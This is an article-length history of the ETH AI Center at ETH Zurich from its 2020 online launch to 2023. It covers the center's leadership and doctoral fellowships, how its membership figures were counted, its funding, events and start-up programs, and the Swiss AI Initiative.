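# The ETH AI Center at ETH Zurich: founding and early history, 2020 to 2023

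## Why ETH Zurich founded an AI center in 2020

The ETH AI Center is the university-wide hub for artificial intelligence (AI) at ETH Zurich, a public university of science and technology in Switzerland with 16 departments. It opened on 20 October 2020 with 29 professorships, each consisting of a professor and their research group, and later grew to more than 100. Andreas Krause, an ETH computer scientist who works on machine learning, became its chair, and the entrepreneur Alexander Ilic became its executive director. The center trains young researchers, supports start-ups and brings AI specialists together with people from other fields who want to use AI. Its stated aim is "trustworthy AI", by which the founders meant systems that are reliable, robust, explainable and fair.

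### AI at ETH before the center

Before 2020, ETH Zurich had plenty of AI research but no single place for it. AI had long been studied in computer science and mathematics, and had spread from there to civil engineering, architecture and the natural and social sciences, according to *Healthy newborns thanks to artificial intelligence*, an article in the 2020 annual report of the ETH Board, which oversees ETH Zurich and its sister institutions. Medical and energy researchers used it too.

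Ilic told a press conference after the launch that AI courses were becoming more and more popular at ETH, according to Swissinfo's *Artificial intelligence won't replace humans*. ETH also had a master's degree in data science, which Krause had helped to design. By 2021, more than a thousand students were attending his introductory machine learning lecture alone, according to the ETH Board's portrait of him, *Mastermind of active machine learning*. Ilic cited the subject's popularity in support of the center, arguing that if students from different fields were already taking the same AI courses, it made sense to bring their departments together as well.

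### The launch

ETH previewed the center in September 2020. On 9 October, Ilic and Krause sent out invitations to its inauguration, which took place online on 20 October. They promised in the invitation that the center would be a leader in "trustworthy, accessible, and inclusive AI systems" that would benefit society as a whole. The Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology, a local association, posted the text on its website.

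The center launched by video stream, which was awkward for an institution that valued physical closeness so highly. In *Swiss research excellence for trustworthy AI*, an article from SwissCore, the Swiss research liaison office in Brussels, Ilic explained that the center needed its own rooms because ideas come up by chance when motivated people get coffee together. The doctoral fellows would have their main offices there, next to start-ups. But the pandemic kept people apart, and Ilic admitted to Swissinfo soon after the launch that the departments had met less often than he would have liked. The center's first premises were in the university district, and it planned to move to larger ones in Oerlikon, in the north of Zurich, in 2022.

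### The reasons the founders gave

Swissinfo asked Ilic why another institute was needed when so many were already doing AI research. He answered that the center would do more than apply existing methods to problems such as climate change. Some problems require researchers to rework the fundamentals of AI, he said, and the reworked methods then open up new applications. Krause gave the ETH Board two examples. One was how to design a neural network that can solve problems in chemistry, a question that requires both chemists and machine learning specialists. The other was how to design reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, so that it uses large amounts of industrial data effectively and safely.

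In its press release for the opening, *ETH opens new centre for AI research* (2020), ETH Zurich conceded that specialists from different fields think differently and often do not know what the others know. A shared building and jointly supervised doctoral students are a plausible remedy for this organizational obstacle.

Visibility was a related motive. Krause spoke of "a central hub for AI at ETH Zurich", and Ilic wanted a focal point for companies and ETH's departments. Detlef Günther, then ETH's vice president for research, stressed dialogue with business, politics and society.

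Ilic gave most of the economic reasons. He told SwissCore that Switzerland consistently ranks high in innovation but produces almost no big technology companies, and that many AI students have job offers before they graduate. The center was meant to reach these students early and encourage them to try a start-up during their studies. Ilic also wanted small and medium-sized firms, which are central to the Swiss economy, to have access to AI. Günther and Krause put more emphasis on talent. The center would recruit young scientists from around the world and train them to run projects across disciplines.

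Krause's remaining argument was that ethics and economic competitiveness depend on each other. At the launch, he said that reliable AI wins public acceptance and that "widespread acceptance is a key competitive advantage". In 2021, he argued that Europeans could shape AI by their own values only if they took a leading role in the technology. Ilic agreed, telling SwissCore that those who pass up the chance to shape AI "have to accept what's happening".

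All of this comes from people who were running the center or paying for it, and who were speaking when they most needed to win support. It is good evidence of what they wanted others to believe about the center, but weaker evidence of why ETH founded it.

### The jaundice app

ETH opened its press release with the example of infant jaundice. About 60 percent of newborns show symptoms, and the condition becomes critical in roughly a tenth of those. Doctors can treat it easily with light therapy if they catch it in time. But mothers and babies now leave the hospital sooner, often within 48 hours, and bilirubin, the yellow pigment that causes jaundice, peaks around the fifth day, so the dangerous phase may begin at home. ETH reported that its researchers had built an app that needs just four indicators to predict jaundice 48 hours before the first symptoms. Julia Vogt, a professor of medical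 data science and a founding member of the center, credited close collaboration between AI researchers and doctors.

The example was meant to prove that AI can help ordinary people, and that this requires computer scientists and doctors to work together. The research behind it supports the second point rather well. Daunhawer, Kasser and colleagues followed 362 newborns, 98 of whom received light therapy, in *Enhanced early prediction of clinically relevant neonatal hyperbilirubinemia with machine learning* (2019). They combined a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Four of the 44 candidate variables were enough: bilirubin level, weight, length of pregnancy and hours since birth.

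ETH's description was less precise than the study, though. The tool estimates how likely a baby is to need light therapy within 48 hours of a bilirubin measurement. It therefore requires a blood test, and by then the baby may already look yellow. The study also appeared more than a year before the center opened, so the app shows the kind of work the founders wanted more of but was not a result of the center.

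The tool wasn't ready for hospitals either. Its web page, the University of Basel's *Phototherapy Prediction*, carries a warning that it is a prototype for educational use and "not for clinical decisions". The ETH Board also described Vogt's projects as still at the research stage.

In a later, harder test, Daunhawer, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Validating the early phototherapy prediction tool across cohorts*, ran the unchanged tool on the records of 1,109 babies born in Regensburg, Germany. Their main measure was the chance that the tool scores a case that went on to need treatment above one that did not, where 50 percent is no better than a coin toss. It fell from 95.2 percent in the original study to 84.6 percent, and retraining on the Regensburg data raised it only to 88.8 percent. Counted by patient, the tool caught 61 of the 154 babies who needed light therapy and raised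 89 false alarms. The researchers attributed part of the drop to a smaller share of premature babies and slightly different local rules for starting treatment. They called for a study that follows new patients before any clinic relies on the tool.

### What "trustworthy" meant

The Regensburg result illustrates a point Krause made in the ETH Board's 2021 interview *Trustworthy AI requires interdisciplinary collaboration*. He argued that one can judge whether an AI system is trustworthy only in the context of a specific application. The issues in medicine do not carry over directly to law or insurance. The required reliability also differs, because a bad film recommendation wastes a viewer's evening, while a mistake by a medical system or a self-driving car can do far more harm.

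He treated the other parts of the definition in the same practical way. Robustness meant that a system should not fail in ways that would baffle a person. For example, a sticker on a road sign can defeat image recognition software but would not confuse a human driver. He did not think explainability required knowing precisely how a system had reached its decision, since nobody knows which neurobiological factors drive a human decision either. People can still explain their reasons, and he wanted researchers to find ways for machines to do something similar. With the road sign, they could check whether the model had relied on the sign itself or on something in the background. Computer scientists could not answer questions of fairness alone, so the center's mix of disciplines had an ethical purpose as well as a scientific one.

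Much of this also belongs to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing unintended harm. Robustness, explanation and safe learning are standard topics in that field, and Krause had worked on safe learning. His example was a drone that learns by experiment. At the start nobody knows exactly which maneuvers will make it crash, so it has to behave cautiously, and it can attempt more as it gathers data. Krause's methods mathematically guarantee safety, but only under specific conditions.

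The interviewer quoted Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who cannot get rid of the spirits he has summoned. This is roughly the worry about loss of control, that people might build a highly capable system and then be unable to correct or stop it. Krause attributed such nightmares partly to science fiction and Hollywood. He was more concerned that people would use current technology blindly or abuse it, and about the harm that unreliable or discriminatory systems could cause. Most people seem to share his priorities. A later University of Zurich survey found more concern about immediate risks than about a future in which AI threatens humanity.

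His view of the technology fitted these priorities. In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, he said machines were useful for specialized tasks but "very far away" from the human ability to carry knowledge across domains and quickly solve very different kinds of problems. General-purpose AI models have since closed much of that gap.

Ilic told Swissinfo that an ethics professor sat on the center's steering committee and that the center wanted to bring some clarity to the scores of competing AI guidelines. When Swissinfo asked how the center would deal with military applications and advise companies on them, he replied that technology is not neutral and that designers are responsible for what they make, but he named no rule or procedure.

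### Did a 2018 letter ask for the center?

Another list of dangers had begun with military uses. When the center opened, the Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology congratulated ETH and said it had been advocating "such a Center" since July 2018. It had written that month to Lino Guzzella, then ETH's president, and Sarah Springman, the rector.

In a surviving 2018 letter from the Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology, *Schaffung eines neuen ETH Lehrstuhls für Ethik und Technologie*, Daniel Stauffacher and Regina Surber recommended a new chair in ethics and technology. They warned of cheap autonomous weapons, cyber warfare, biased data that leads to unjust court decisions, and disinformation. They wanted ethicists and technologists to learn from each other, and companies to be involved. Their request did not mention an AI research center. In October 2020, Stauffacher himself reminded Guzzella's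 successor, Joël Mesot, that the letter had proposed a chair.

The center's founders also talked about ethics, dialogue between disciplines and ties to business, which were themes in the Hub's 2018 letter. But ETH did not mention the letter in its press release, and the Hub has offered no evidence that the letter influenced the decision. ETH's appointment of Margarita Boenig-Liptsin and Nadia Mazouz to professorships concerned with ethics, technology and society was much closer to what the letter had requested, and the Hub later pointed out that the appointments had followed the letter.

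## Leadership, founding faculty and the fellowship program

### The chair and the executive director

Andreas Krause, a professor, was the center's founding chair and set its scientific direction. Alexander Ilic came from the technology industry to run the center as executive director.

Krause finished his studies at the Technical University of Munich in 2004, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2008 and taught at Caltech before moving to ETH in 2011. He studies how a machine should choose the data it learns from. The ETH Board explained this work when he won the Rössler Prize, ETH's most generous research award, in 2021. An active learner selects the images it would learn the most from, and experts label only those, which saves time and money compared with a conventional image classifier that learns from whatever images people have labeled.

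This gets harder when the system has to act while it learns. It may never find anything better if it sticks to what has worked so far, but constant experimenting wastes effort and may do damage. In 2010, Krause and three colleagues published a method that scores each option by its predicted payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty and tries the one with the highest score. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this method balances these risks well. Krause also brought submodular functions, which describe diminishing returns, into machine learning. For example, a city's tenth water-quality sensor usually adds less information than its first, and he and his colleagues used this property to work out where to place the sensors.

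Krause had worked on both theory and applications long before he chaired the ETH AI Center, which was meant to connect the two. According to *Prof. Andreas Krause*, a profile by the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, he had also held a leading post at the Swiss Data Science Center, and he co-founded LatticeFlow, an ETH spin-off.

Ilic also had academic credentials. According to *Alexander Ilic*, a profile by the Geneva science foundation GESDA, he held a master's degree from Munich, a doctorate from ETH and a habilitation, the traditional qualification for a professorship in German-speaking countries, from the University of St. Gallen. But he had made his career in start-ups. In late 2007 he met the three other founders of Dacuda in an entrepreneurship class at ETH. According to *Dacuda*, a profile of the company, they had little more than an idea for a computer mouse that doubles as a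 scanner. They spent a year and their own money on a first demo, a wooden box with an ordinary webcam inside.

Dacuda later developed software for capturing the world in 3D with a smartphone. In 2017 Magic Leap, an American maker of augmented reality glasses, bought this part of the business and put Ilic in charge of its new Swiss office. GESDA says that Magic Leap acquired Dacuda itself, but Startupticker's *Magic Leap buys Dacuda's 3D division* and Venture Kick's *Magic Leap acquires 3D division of Dacuda* (2017) both report that Dacuda sold only the 3D division and kept its other products. Ilic stayed at Magic Leap until August 2020 and built up two research centers, one in Zurich for computer vision and deep learning and one in Lausanne for photonics. He brought to ETH experience of starting a company, selling part of it and hiring researchers for a large one.

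GESDA also calls Ilic a co-founder of the center, as does Swisspreneur's *The AI Takeover, in Switzerland & Abroad* (2024). ETH Zurich did not use that title in its press release for the opening. In the release, Krause said he was "delighted" Ilic had agreed to take on the role, which sounds as if Ilic joined a project others had already planned. But he was there from the first day, which may be all that "co-founder" means.

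### Members and founding professors

ETH set up three kinds of membership. Core members were professors who specialized in the fundamentals of AI, such as machine learning, perception and language. Associate members could come from any ETH department, from other institutions or from companies, and joined to work on shared research projects. Fellows were young researchers whom the center paid and recruited from around the world. Only core members could be a fellow's main supervisor, so AI specialists had the most say over the center's research training, even though it was open to every discipline.

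In September 2020, ETH was planning for about 20 core professors. The center opened a month later with 29, from seven departments. ETH's press release did not list the professors or their departments. Julia Vogt of the jaundice app was an early member, and Ce Zhang, an assistant professor whose group tried to make AI easier to use, was one of the 29. Modulos (2020), a company Zhang had co-founded, announced his membership two days after the opening and said he would remain its head of research. Krause, Ilic and Zhang had all co-founded companies, which suggests that Ilic was not the only one at the center interested in start-ups.

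### How the center chose its doctoral fellows

The fellows were meant to connect these professors. *Guidelines for ETH AI Center Doctoral Fellowships* (ETH AI Center, 2020), dated the month the center opened, required applicants to have an excellent academic record and a master's degree in computer science, physics, engineering, applied mathematics or another relevant field. They also had to meet ETH's general requirements for doctoral students. Applicants sent in a CV, transcripts, the names of two or three referees and a letter of one or two pages about the research area that interested them, but did not need a detailed research plan until after admission.

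The center suggested eleven areas of AI fundamentals and nine areas of application to applicants. Four of the eleven directly matched its promise of trustworthy AI: interpretability and explainability; safety, reliability and robustness; fairness and bias; and privacy. The others ranged from the mathematics of machine learning to neuroscience. The applications included medicine, finance, sustainability, robotics and the future of work, which the center grouped with ethics and policy. Applicants did not have to work on safety or fairness, as long as their interests fit the center's very broad vision.

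Selection took up to 14 weeks. The center's professors assessed the written applications in weeks 4 to 6, and a Doctoral Selection Committee then drew up a shortlist. Interviews followed between weeks 8 and 12, by video or in Zurich at the center's expense. Candidates presented a past research project, which could come from their studies, an internship or a start-up. They then answered questions about their research interests, their career plans and what they would add to the center. Some also had to solve problems or write a few lines of code. The committee made its decisions between weeks 9 and 13, and the center informed the candidates by week 14. Rejected candidates could apply again.

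The assessors gave the most weight to scientific ability. They judged each candidate's past performance relative to their opportunities and career stage. They also considered strengths in an application area, the ability to work in a mixed team and any interest in entrepreneurship.

A successful candidate then learned which core member would be their supervisor. That professor contacted them about the research plan and about finding a second adviser, typically from an application area. Candidates had named such an area when they applied but did not yet have a partner in it, so the student and supervisor still had to find someone who wanted to work with them. Choosing the student and the AI specialist first was practical for a program run by AI specialists, but it made the interdisciplinary part of the project less certain than the AI part.

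ETH employed the fellows for three years at its standard doctoral salary. In return, they took courses, helped with teaching, reported on their progress and took part in the center's workshops and summer schools. They could also choose a track for practical experience in industry or entrepreneurship. The committee could give fellows making good progress up to one more year to finish their theses.

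### The first cohort

The center had planned to award 10 to 15 doctoral fellowships a year. By October 2021, 17 doctoral students and eight postdoctoral researchers had started work, according to an ETH article that Science|Business republished.

Jelena Trisovic, one of the first doctoral fellows, was among the two percent of applicants who got one of these places, according to *At robot training camp* (2023), a portrait by the ETH Zurich Foundation, which raises funds for the university. Jakub Mačina, another member of the first cohort, puts the acceptance rate below four percent on his website, which is consistent with that figure. If two percent is right and applies to the doctoral places alone, about 850 people applied for the 17 places.

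The center particularly wanted more women to apply. In November 2021 Jane Zurbrügg, a student assistant there, posted the next call to an online group for women in machine learning. Her message, *ETH AI Center Fellowship Opportunities* (Zurbrügg, 2021), gave deadlines of 30 November for doctoral applicants and 15 December for postdoctoral applicants. The doctoral program has since shrunk, and the center offered only 5 to 8 places in its call for the 2025 cohort.

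### Two supervisors in practice

Krause told the ETH Board in 2021 that many of the most exciting questions come up where disciplines meet. A doctoral student normally belongs to one research group and learns its methods, but a student with two supervisors has to explain each group's work to the other and find a problem that interests both. Joint supervision suited Ilic's hope that applications and AI fundamentals would shape each other.

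ETH already had experience with shared supervision. At the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems, its partnership with Max Planck researchers in Germany, doctoral fellows had an adviser at each institute and spent time at both. Nearly 40 researchers had completed their training there by about 2020, according to Cyber Valley's *Research beacons MPI-IS and ETH Zurich strengthen cooperation*. The AI center also used two supervisors, but to connect disciplines within ETH rather than institutes in different countries.

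Mačina, who publishes as Macina, is an example of how this could work. ETH Zurich Foundation's *Researchers looking into AI* (2021) already listed him as a doctoral student who wanted to bring AI and the learning sciences together. According to a later portrait, Zeller's *Smarter learning with AI* (2025), he had studied computer science in Bratislava and spent four years as a developer at Exponea, a customer data start-up. His advisers at ETH were Mrinmaya Sachan, a computer scientist who works on language, and Manu Kapur, a professor of learning sciences. Kapur had developed "productive failure", a method in which students first struggle with problems that are still too hard for them and then get the explanation. Chatbots tend to answer at once, but Mačina wanted to build models that would help students find the answer themselves.

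This led to his first papers. He and his co-authors said his fellowship had made *Automatic Generation of Socratic Subquestions for Teaching Math Word Problems* (2022) possible. The next paper, *Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2023), found that language models made poor tutors because they often misjudged students' solutions and gave answers away too quickly.

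Training better AI tutors requires examples of good tutoring, but recording real lessons raises privacy problems, and untrained online workers often produce poor dialogues. For *MathDial*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023) therefore recruited 91 people with teaching experience to tutor a language model that played a sixth-grade student. They had ChatGPT solve each math problem 50 times and gave the simulated student one of the most common wrong solutions. Before every reply, the teacher had to choose a type of move: focus the student on the next step, probe the underlying idea, tell the student part of the answer, or keep the conversation going. The distinction between focusing and probing comes from the learning sciences.

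They collected 2,861 conversations. The teachers believed they had cleared up the student's confusion in almost 89 percent of them, and in about 75 percent they had done so mainly by asking questions. ChatGPT did much worse as a tutor, revealing the solution 66 percent of the time and giving incorrect feedback 59 percent of the time. The researchers then trained smaller, open models on the conversations and tested them on students simulated by language models. The smaller models got these students to the right answer about as often as ChatGPT did, and gave away the solution less often. Because the students were simulated, the result does not show that children would learn more.

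Sachan and Kapur co-authored all three papers. This is good evidence that a computer science group and a learning sciences group collaborated, and that the fellowship helped pay for the work. The two professors might have worked together without the center, but Mačina's project needed both of them.

Trisovic's case is less clear. In most robots, one module perceives the surroundings and passes its results, such as a map, to another that controls movement. If the map is wrong, the robot cannot detect the error and moves incorrectly. Trisovic wanted to connect perception and control more closely, and tested her methods with self-driving toy cars on a miniature racetrack. In 2023 she was dividing her time between the center, Melanie Zeilinger's control group and Fisher Yu's computer vision group.

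On her website, Trisovic says her thesis is about "the interface between control and vision". But all three 2025 papers she lists there have Zeilinger as a co-author and none has Yu, so they offer no evidence that the two groups worked together.

Other fellows had supervisors in closely related fields. Nikola Konstantinov, a postdoctoral fellow from 2022, worked with Martin Vechev and Fanny Yang, according to INSAIT's *Dr. Nikola Konstantinov*. Both are computer scientists. The center now explicitly allows projects that stay within AI fundamentals, as long as the two supervisors come from different fields. It also gives both supervisors equal weight, whereas in 2020 the core member was the supervisor and the other professor was an adviser.

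Completed doctorates are of little use for judging the early years, because the ETH AI Center (2025) announced only in 2025 that its second doctoral fellow, Daniil Dmitriev, had graduated.

In *Talent for advanced AI* (Rietz, 2025), two fellows who arrived in late 2023 described working in more than one lab. Paola Malsot, who studies how tumors interact with immune cells, said that her two labs had different research cultures and she had needed time to adapt. Riccardo De Santi, who works between computer science and chemistry in three labs, including Krause's, had also found it hard at first to reconcile the labs' ways of working. Both said they were by then happy with the arrangement. They were speaking to the foundation that raises money for the fellowships, so their account of the early difficulties is probably more informative than their praise.

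## Growth in members, money and activities, 2020 to 2023

### Counting the members

The fellows were always a small part of the center. Most members were professors who already had research groups at ETH. By ETH's count, the number of these professors more than tripled in the year after the center opened.

All the published counts come from ETH or from organizations that work with it. The launch figure is in *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich* (2020), ETH's press release as republished by ELLIS, a European network of machine learning sites that the center was about to join. The ETH Board gave a higher figure in its annual report for 2020, and Greater Zurich Area, the region's business promotion agency, has another on an undated page. Science|Business (2021) republished ETH's article on the center's first anniversary. The later figures are in the center's call for doctoral applicants,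 *PhD in Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence @ ETH AI Center* (Gharibi, 2022), and in two publications by the ETH Zurich Foundation, which raises money for the university: *Dieter Schwarz Foundation funds professorships and talented researchers at ETH Zurich* (2022) and *Annual Report 2023*.

| Date | Professorships | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 29 (core members) | ELLIS |
| Annual report for 2020 | 81 | ETH Board |
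| Undated, probably 2021 | over 93 | Greater Zurich Area |
| October 2021 | 102 | Science Business |
| September 2022 | about 102 | ETH Zurich Foundation |
| November 2022 | over 110 | Gharibi |
| 2023 | more than 110 | ETH Zurich Foundation |

Much of the jump from 29 to 81 probably came from a change in whom ETH counted. The 29 were all core members, from seven departments. The 81 came from all 16 departments, so the ETH Board had almost certainly added the associate members. The later totals also combine the two groups. In the autumn of 2022, Warsaw University of Technology's *Promotion of ETH AI Fellowship Program 2023*, which passed on the center's call to Polish students, described the center's 110 professors as main or affiliated faculty. ETH nevertheless compared 29 with 102 in its anniversary article as if both figures covered the same groups. The center grew in its first year, but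 probably by less than that comparison suggests.

The figure of 93 lies between the ETH Board's 81 and the 102 of October 2021, so the agency most likely got it in the first nine or ten months of 2021. But Greater Zurich Area was still using it in 2026, so it doesn't help much in dating a page. The "about 102" of September 2022 looks out of date, since the fundraisers had already used it in December 2021, and Greater Zurich Area (2022) reported 110 professorships a month later. Growth then slowed. In February 2025, ETH Zurich's advertisement for a second director, *Co-Director ETH AI Center* (2025), still gave only "over 120" professors.

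Professors who joined the center already had a chair and a research group and became affiliated with it, so the increase of 73 between October 2020 and October 2021 does not mean that ETH hired 73 new professors. ETH said the 102 affiliated professors were almost a fifth of all its professorships, which implies a total of more than 510.

The 100th member was Judit Szulágyi, a professor of computational astrophysics. By then the membership extended well beyond people who develop AI methods to people who might only want to use them. The founders had wanted this because they hoped to connect AI specialists with everyone else. But the number of members doesn't measure how many connections resulted, since a professor who supervised two fellows added no more to it than one who had only signed up.

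The figure of 1,500 researchers is even easier to misread. In its English announcement of September 2022, ETH Zurich Foundation wrote that more than 1,500 researchers belonged to the center alongside the professors. The German version, ETH Zurich Foundation (2022), more accurately refers to the professors "with" over 1,500 researchers. Zurich Art Weekend's *Institutional Partner* specifies that these are doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. They worked in the professors' groups, about 15 per professor, and most were hired by those professors rather than by the center, which had chosen only 25 fellows for its first cohort. ETH Zurich still gave the figure of 1,500 in 2025, when the center had almost 20 more professors, so it is a very rough number.

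In November 2022 the center listed about 110 ETH professorships and five groups from outside ETH, at the universities of Zurich and St. Gallen. At least one of the five had joined by 7 November 2021, when Seuken (2021) signed *Lecturer / Postdoc in Artificial Intelligence (100% or part-time)*, a job advertisement for his group at the University of Zurich, as associated faculty of the center. He also promised the successful candidate an affiliation with the center, so membership could spread within a group without new money or a new project. The center still listed five outside groups in its call for the 2025 fellows.

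### Who paid

Fellows need salaries, whereas affiliating a professor costs very little. In December 2021 the ETH Zurich Foundation reported that private individuals and the Heidi Ras Stiftung, a charitable foundation, were funding the fellowship program, but it did not say how much they had given.

In November 2022 Gharibi offered new doctoral fellows 70,300 Swiss francs in the first year, 75,300 in the second and 80,320 in the third, about 226,000 francs in total. At those rates, salaries for the 17 doctoral students in the first cohort would have come to roughly 3.8 million francs over three years. This estimate excludes the eight postdoctoral researchers, the employer's social insurance contributions and any fourth year.

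On 14 September 2022, ETH announced a gift from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, the charitable foundation of a German entrepreneur. Part of the gift went to the center for more fellowships. The rest funded two new ETH professorships, one in educational technology and one in computer visualization.

The fundraisers wrote that the fellowships would let the center greatly expand its research, but two months later it advertised five to eight doctoral places, fewer than half the number it had filled in 2021. The new money may have replaced some of the old or gone to postdoctoral researchers. Some of it certainly went to doctoral students, since Rietz reports that the Dieter Schwarz Foundation was funding Paola Malsot and Riccardo De Santi, who had started in late 2023.

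In December 2023 ETH and the same foundation agreed on a much larger partnership, which is to last 30 years. Michele De Lorenzi, managing director of the new campus that ETH is building in the German city of Heilbronn, writes in *ETH Zurich Campus Heilbronn* (2026) that the foundation will pay for 15 professorships there and five in Zurich, and that its donation is the largest ETH has ever received. The donation is for the campus and the professorships, not the AI center, although the ETH Zurich Foundation mentioned the center in the same editorial in which it celebrated the agreement.

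The size of the 2022 gift is not public. The ETH Zurich Foundation does sometimes publish amounts. For example, it wrote in its 2023 annual report that Fondation Botnar was giving another 50 million francs to a child health research center in Basel. But it gave no figure for the AI center in that report or in *Highlights 2022*, and ETH does not seem to have published a budget for the center. Donors clearly mattered to the fellowships, but nobody outside ETH can tell how much of the rest, such as staff, rooms and events, the university paid for from its public funds.

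### The move to Oerlikon

ETH had planned to move the center from the university district to the Andreasturm, a tower in Oerlikon, in 2022. The move seems to have happened slightly early. In his November 2021 advertisement, Seuken wrote that the center was three minutes' walk from his department, which is in Oerlikon, though he might have been describing rooms the center was about to occupy. By March 2022, Zurich Art Weekend's *ETH AI Center* gave the tower's address, Andreasstrasse 5. A later listing, Euresearch's *AI + X Summit*, puts the center's office on the 19th floor.

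Greater Zurich Area reported that the fellows worked under one roof and regularly exchanged ideas, as Ilic had hoped. But most of the 1,500 researchers in the members' groups presumably stayed in their own departments and mainly came to the center for visits and events.

### Events, start-ups and art

The most visible of these events was AI+X, in which X stands for any field where AI might be useful. The center and the ETH Foresight Hub started the series in 2020, and it led up to a one-day summit in an Oerlikon event hall on 15 October 2021. According to Science|Business, more than 900 people from industry and research came to discuss AI in areas such as climate change, retail, privacy, legal work and construction. ETH researchers presented work on swimming robots, road traffic and the monitoring of Covid-19.

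Participants in one workshop concluded that talent and leadership would determine how well the AI sector in Zurich and Switzerland did, once it had access to data and the latest technology. The center's founders had been arguing nearly the same thing since 2020, and the agreement is unsurprising because the center organized the event.

The summit more than doubled in size the next year. Greater Zurich Area (2022) reported over 2,000 visitors and described this as the "annual" attendance, although it was only the second summit. In October 2023 the center organized the summit with the student association ETH Entrepreneur Club and the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW). ZHAW contributed workshops on finance, with speakers from the banks UBS and Zürcher Kantonalbank (ZHAW, 2023). ZHAW (2025) again reported more than 2,000 participants at that year's summit, so attendance seems to have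 leveled off after 2022.

The center also taught people how to start companies. Viviana Gropengiesser ran its entrepreneurship program, and ETH credited her with making such training a permanent part of the center through initiatives such as Talent Kick. Talent Kick appears to be the student program that the Kick Foundation described in its report for 2023. Students spend the first semester in boot camps, workshops and coaching, where they try to form a team. The best teams get some start-up money and spend up to three more semesters testing their idea. The program was not limited to ETH or to AI, and in 2023 it accepted 46 of 131 applicants, from 13 universities.

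The center and the ETH Entrepreneur Club created the Dandelion Entrepreneurship Award for professors who encourage talented people to start companies. Students, doctoral candidates and postdoctoral researchers make the nominations. Ilic said that such professors were important for Swiss start-ups.

It is hard to tell whether any of this led to more start-ups. ETH founders set up a record 43 spin-offs in 2023, 12 of them with clear links to AI, according to Bionity's *ETH spin-offs* (2024). But these figures cover the whole university in the year after the release of ChatGPT, when people were founding AI companies almost everywhere, and ETH did not credit the center with any of the 12. ETH had promised at the launch that the center would become an incubator for AI start-ups. The fundraisers later wrote in ETH Zurich Foundation's *Artificial intelligence* that it was one, but did not name a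 company it had helped.

One start-up, the ETH spin-off LatticeFlow, did work with the center on research. Greater Zurich Area describes their project with the Swiss federal railways (SBB) and the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility on AI for safety-critical work, such as the maintenance of tracks and trains. The project fit the center's promise of reliable AI, because a missed crack in a rail can kill people. But Krause, the center's chair, had co-founded LatticeFlow, so the project does not show that the center could attract start-ups with no previous ties to it.

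Greater Zurich Area (2026) lists research partnerships with larger companies, namely Meta, Google, IBM and Ilic's former employer, Magic Leap, though some of these may be recent. In December 2021 Alessandro Curioni, the head of IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, praised the center in an interview with the ETH Zurich Foundation and spoke of synergies between universities and industry, but did not mention a joint project.

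The center also had an art program. By October 2021 the artist Nora Al-Badri and the curator Adrian Notz had started work there, investigating how art engages with AI. A foundation that ETH did not name supported their work. Al-Badri has a German-Iraqi background and a degree in political science. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Nora Al-Badri*, her art deals with the politics of new technologies and their potential to emancipate people.

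In March 2022 Al-Badri discussed art and AI in public with Ilic and Sabine Himmelsbach, who directs a museum of electronic art in Basel. In its description for Zurich Art Weekend, the center wrote that art could provide feedback, inspire ideas and change "the hearts & minds of people involved", as well as communicate research to the public. Al-Badri later became a lecturer at ETH, but it would be difficult to show that she changed how anyone at the center built an AI system.

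### The Swiss AI Initiative

On 4 December 2023, ETH and EPFL, its sister university in Lausanne, announced the Swiss AI Initiative. Researchers from about a dozen Swiss institutions would build large AI models together, including large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. This needed much closer cooperation than the center had required until then. Professors could join the center without changing how they worked, and even a fellowship only required two groups to agree on one project.

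The initiative depended on Alps, a new supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano, which ETH runs. Alps was due to start work in February 2024 with 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train AI models. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*, the initiative would get ten million GPU hours over the next 12 months. That equals about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, on all of Alps, so the universities were giving the initiative a large share of the machine while leaving most of it to other users.

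The universities' main argument was independence. Christian Wolfrum, by then ETH's vice president for research, said that science had to take a pioneering role in AI and not leave the field to a few multinational corporations. Jan Hesthaven, EPFL's provost, wanted everyone to be able to find out how the models had been trained and on what data. The universities also planned specialized models for medicine, robotics and climate science, and promised to share their models and software as openly as possible with companies and public services. Ilic had wanted smaller firms to have access to AI since 2020, and sharing models and software was a more concrete way to provide it than events and partnerships.

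Swissinfo's *Swiss initiative aims for global leadership in AI* covered the launch but added little to the press release. More than 75 professors had signed up by then. As with the center's membership, that number indicates interest but doesn't measure how much work each professor would do.

The two universities launched the initiative in their own names. They said only one thing about their AI centers, that the centers would work closely together in future, along with the Swiss Data Science Center. In 2026, members of the ETH AI Center hold three of the six votes on the steering committee, according to Swiss AI Initiative's *Organization*. Computer scientist Ana Klimovic, mathematician Siddhartha Mishra and Krause have one vote each. EPFL's AI center has the other three. Ilic sits on the executive committee.

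The steering committee decides who gets resources, a power the center had hardly needed before except to choose its fellows. The center could add a 103rd professor without taking anything from the other 102, but GPU hours used for a language model are not available for a climate model, so the committee has to set priorities and turn some requests down. The initiative therefore gave the center's leaders a say, shared equally with Lausanne, over a scarce resource that many members wanted.

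In 2024 the two universities founded the Swiss National AI Institute to run the initiative, with Ilic as one of its two executive directors. The ETH Board is contributing 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. Researchers at the two universities and the supercomputing center have since built Apertus, a fully open language model that supports more than 1,000 languages, according to the Swiss Bankers Association. The Swiss company Proton now offers version 1.5 in its AI assistant. In 2026 the initiative involves more than 800 researchers. According to EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*, that year's projects will receive 10 to 20 million GPU hours, and the calls are also open to researchers from abroad.

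## How the center was positioned against AI centers abroad

The wish for independence from large foreign companies that ETH and EPFL expressed in 2023 goes back to the center's beginnings. When ETH previewed the center in September 2020, it pointed to heavy AI investment in the United States and China and proposed that Switzerland and the rest of Europe respond with European cooperation and trustworthy AI.

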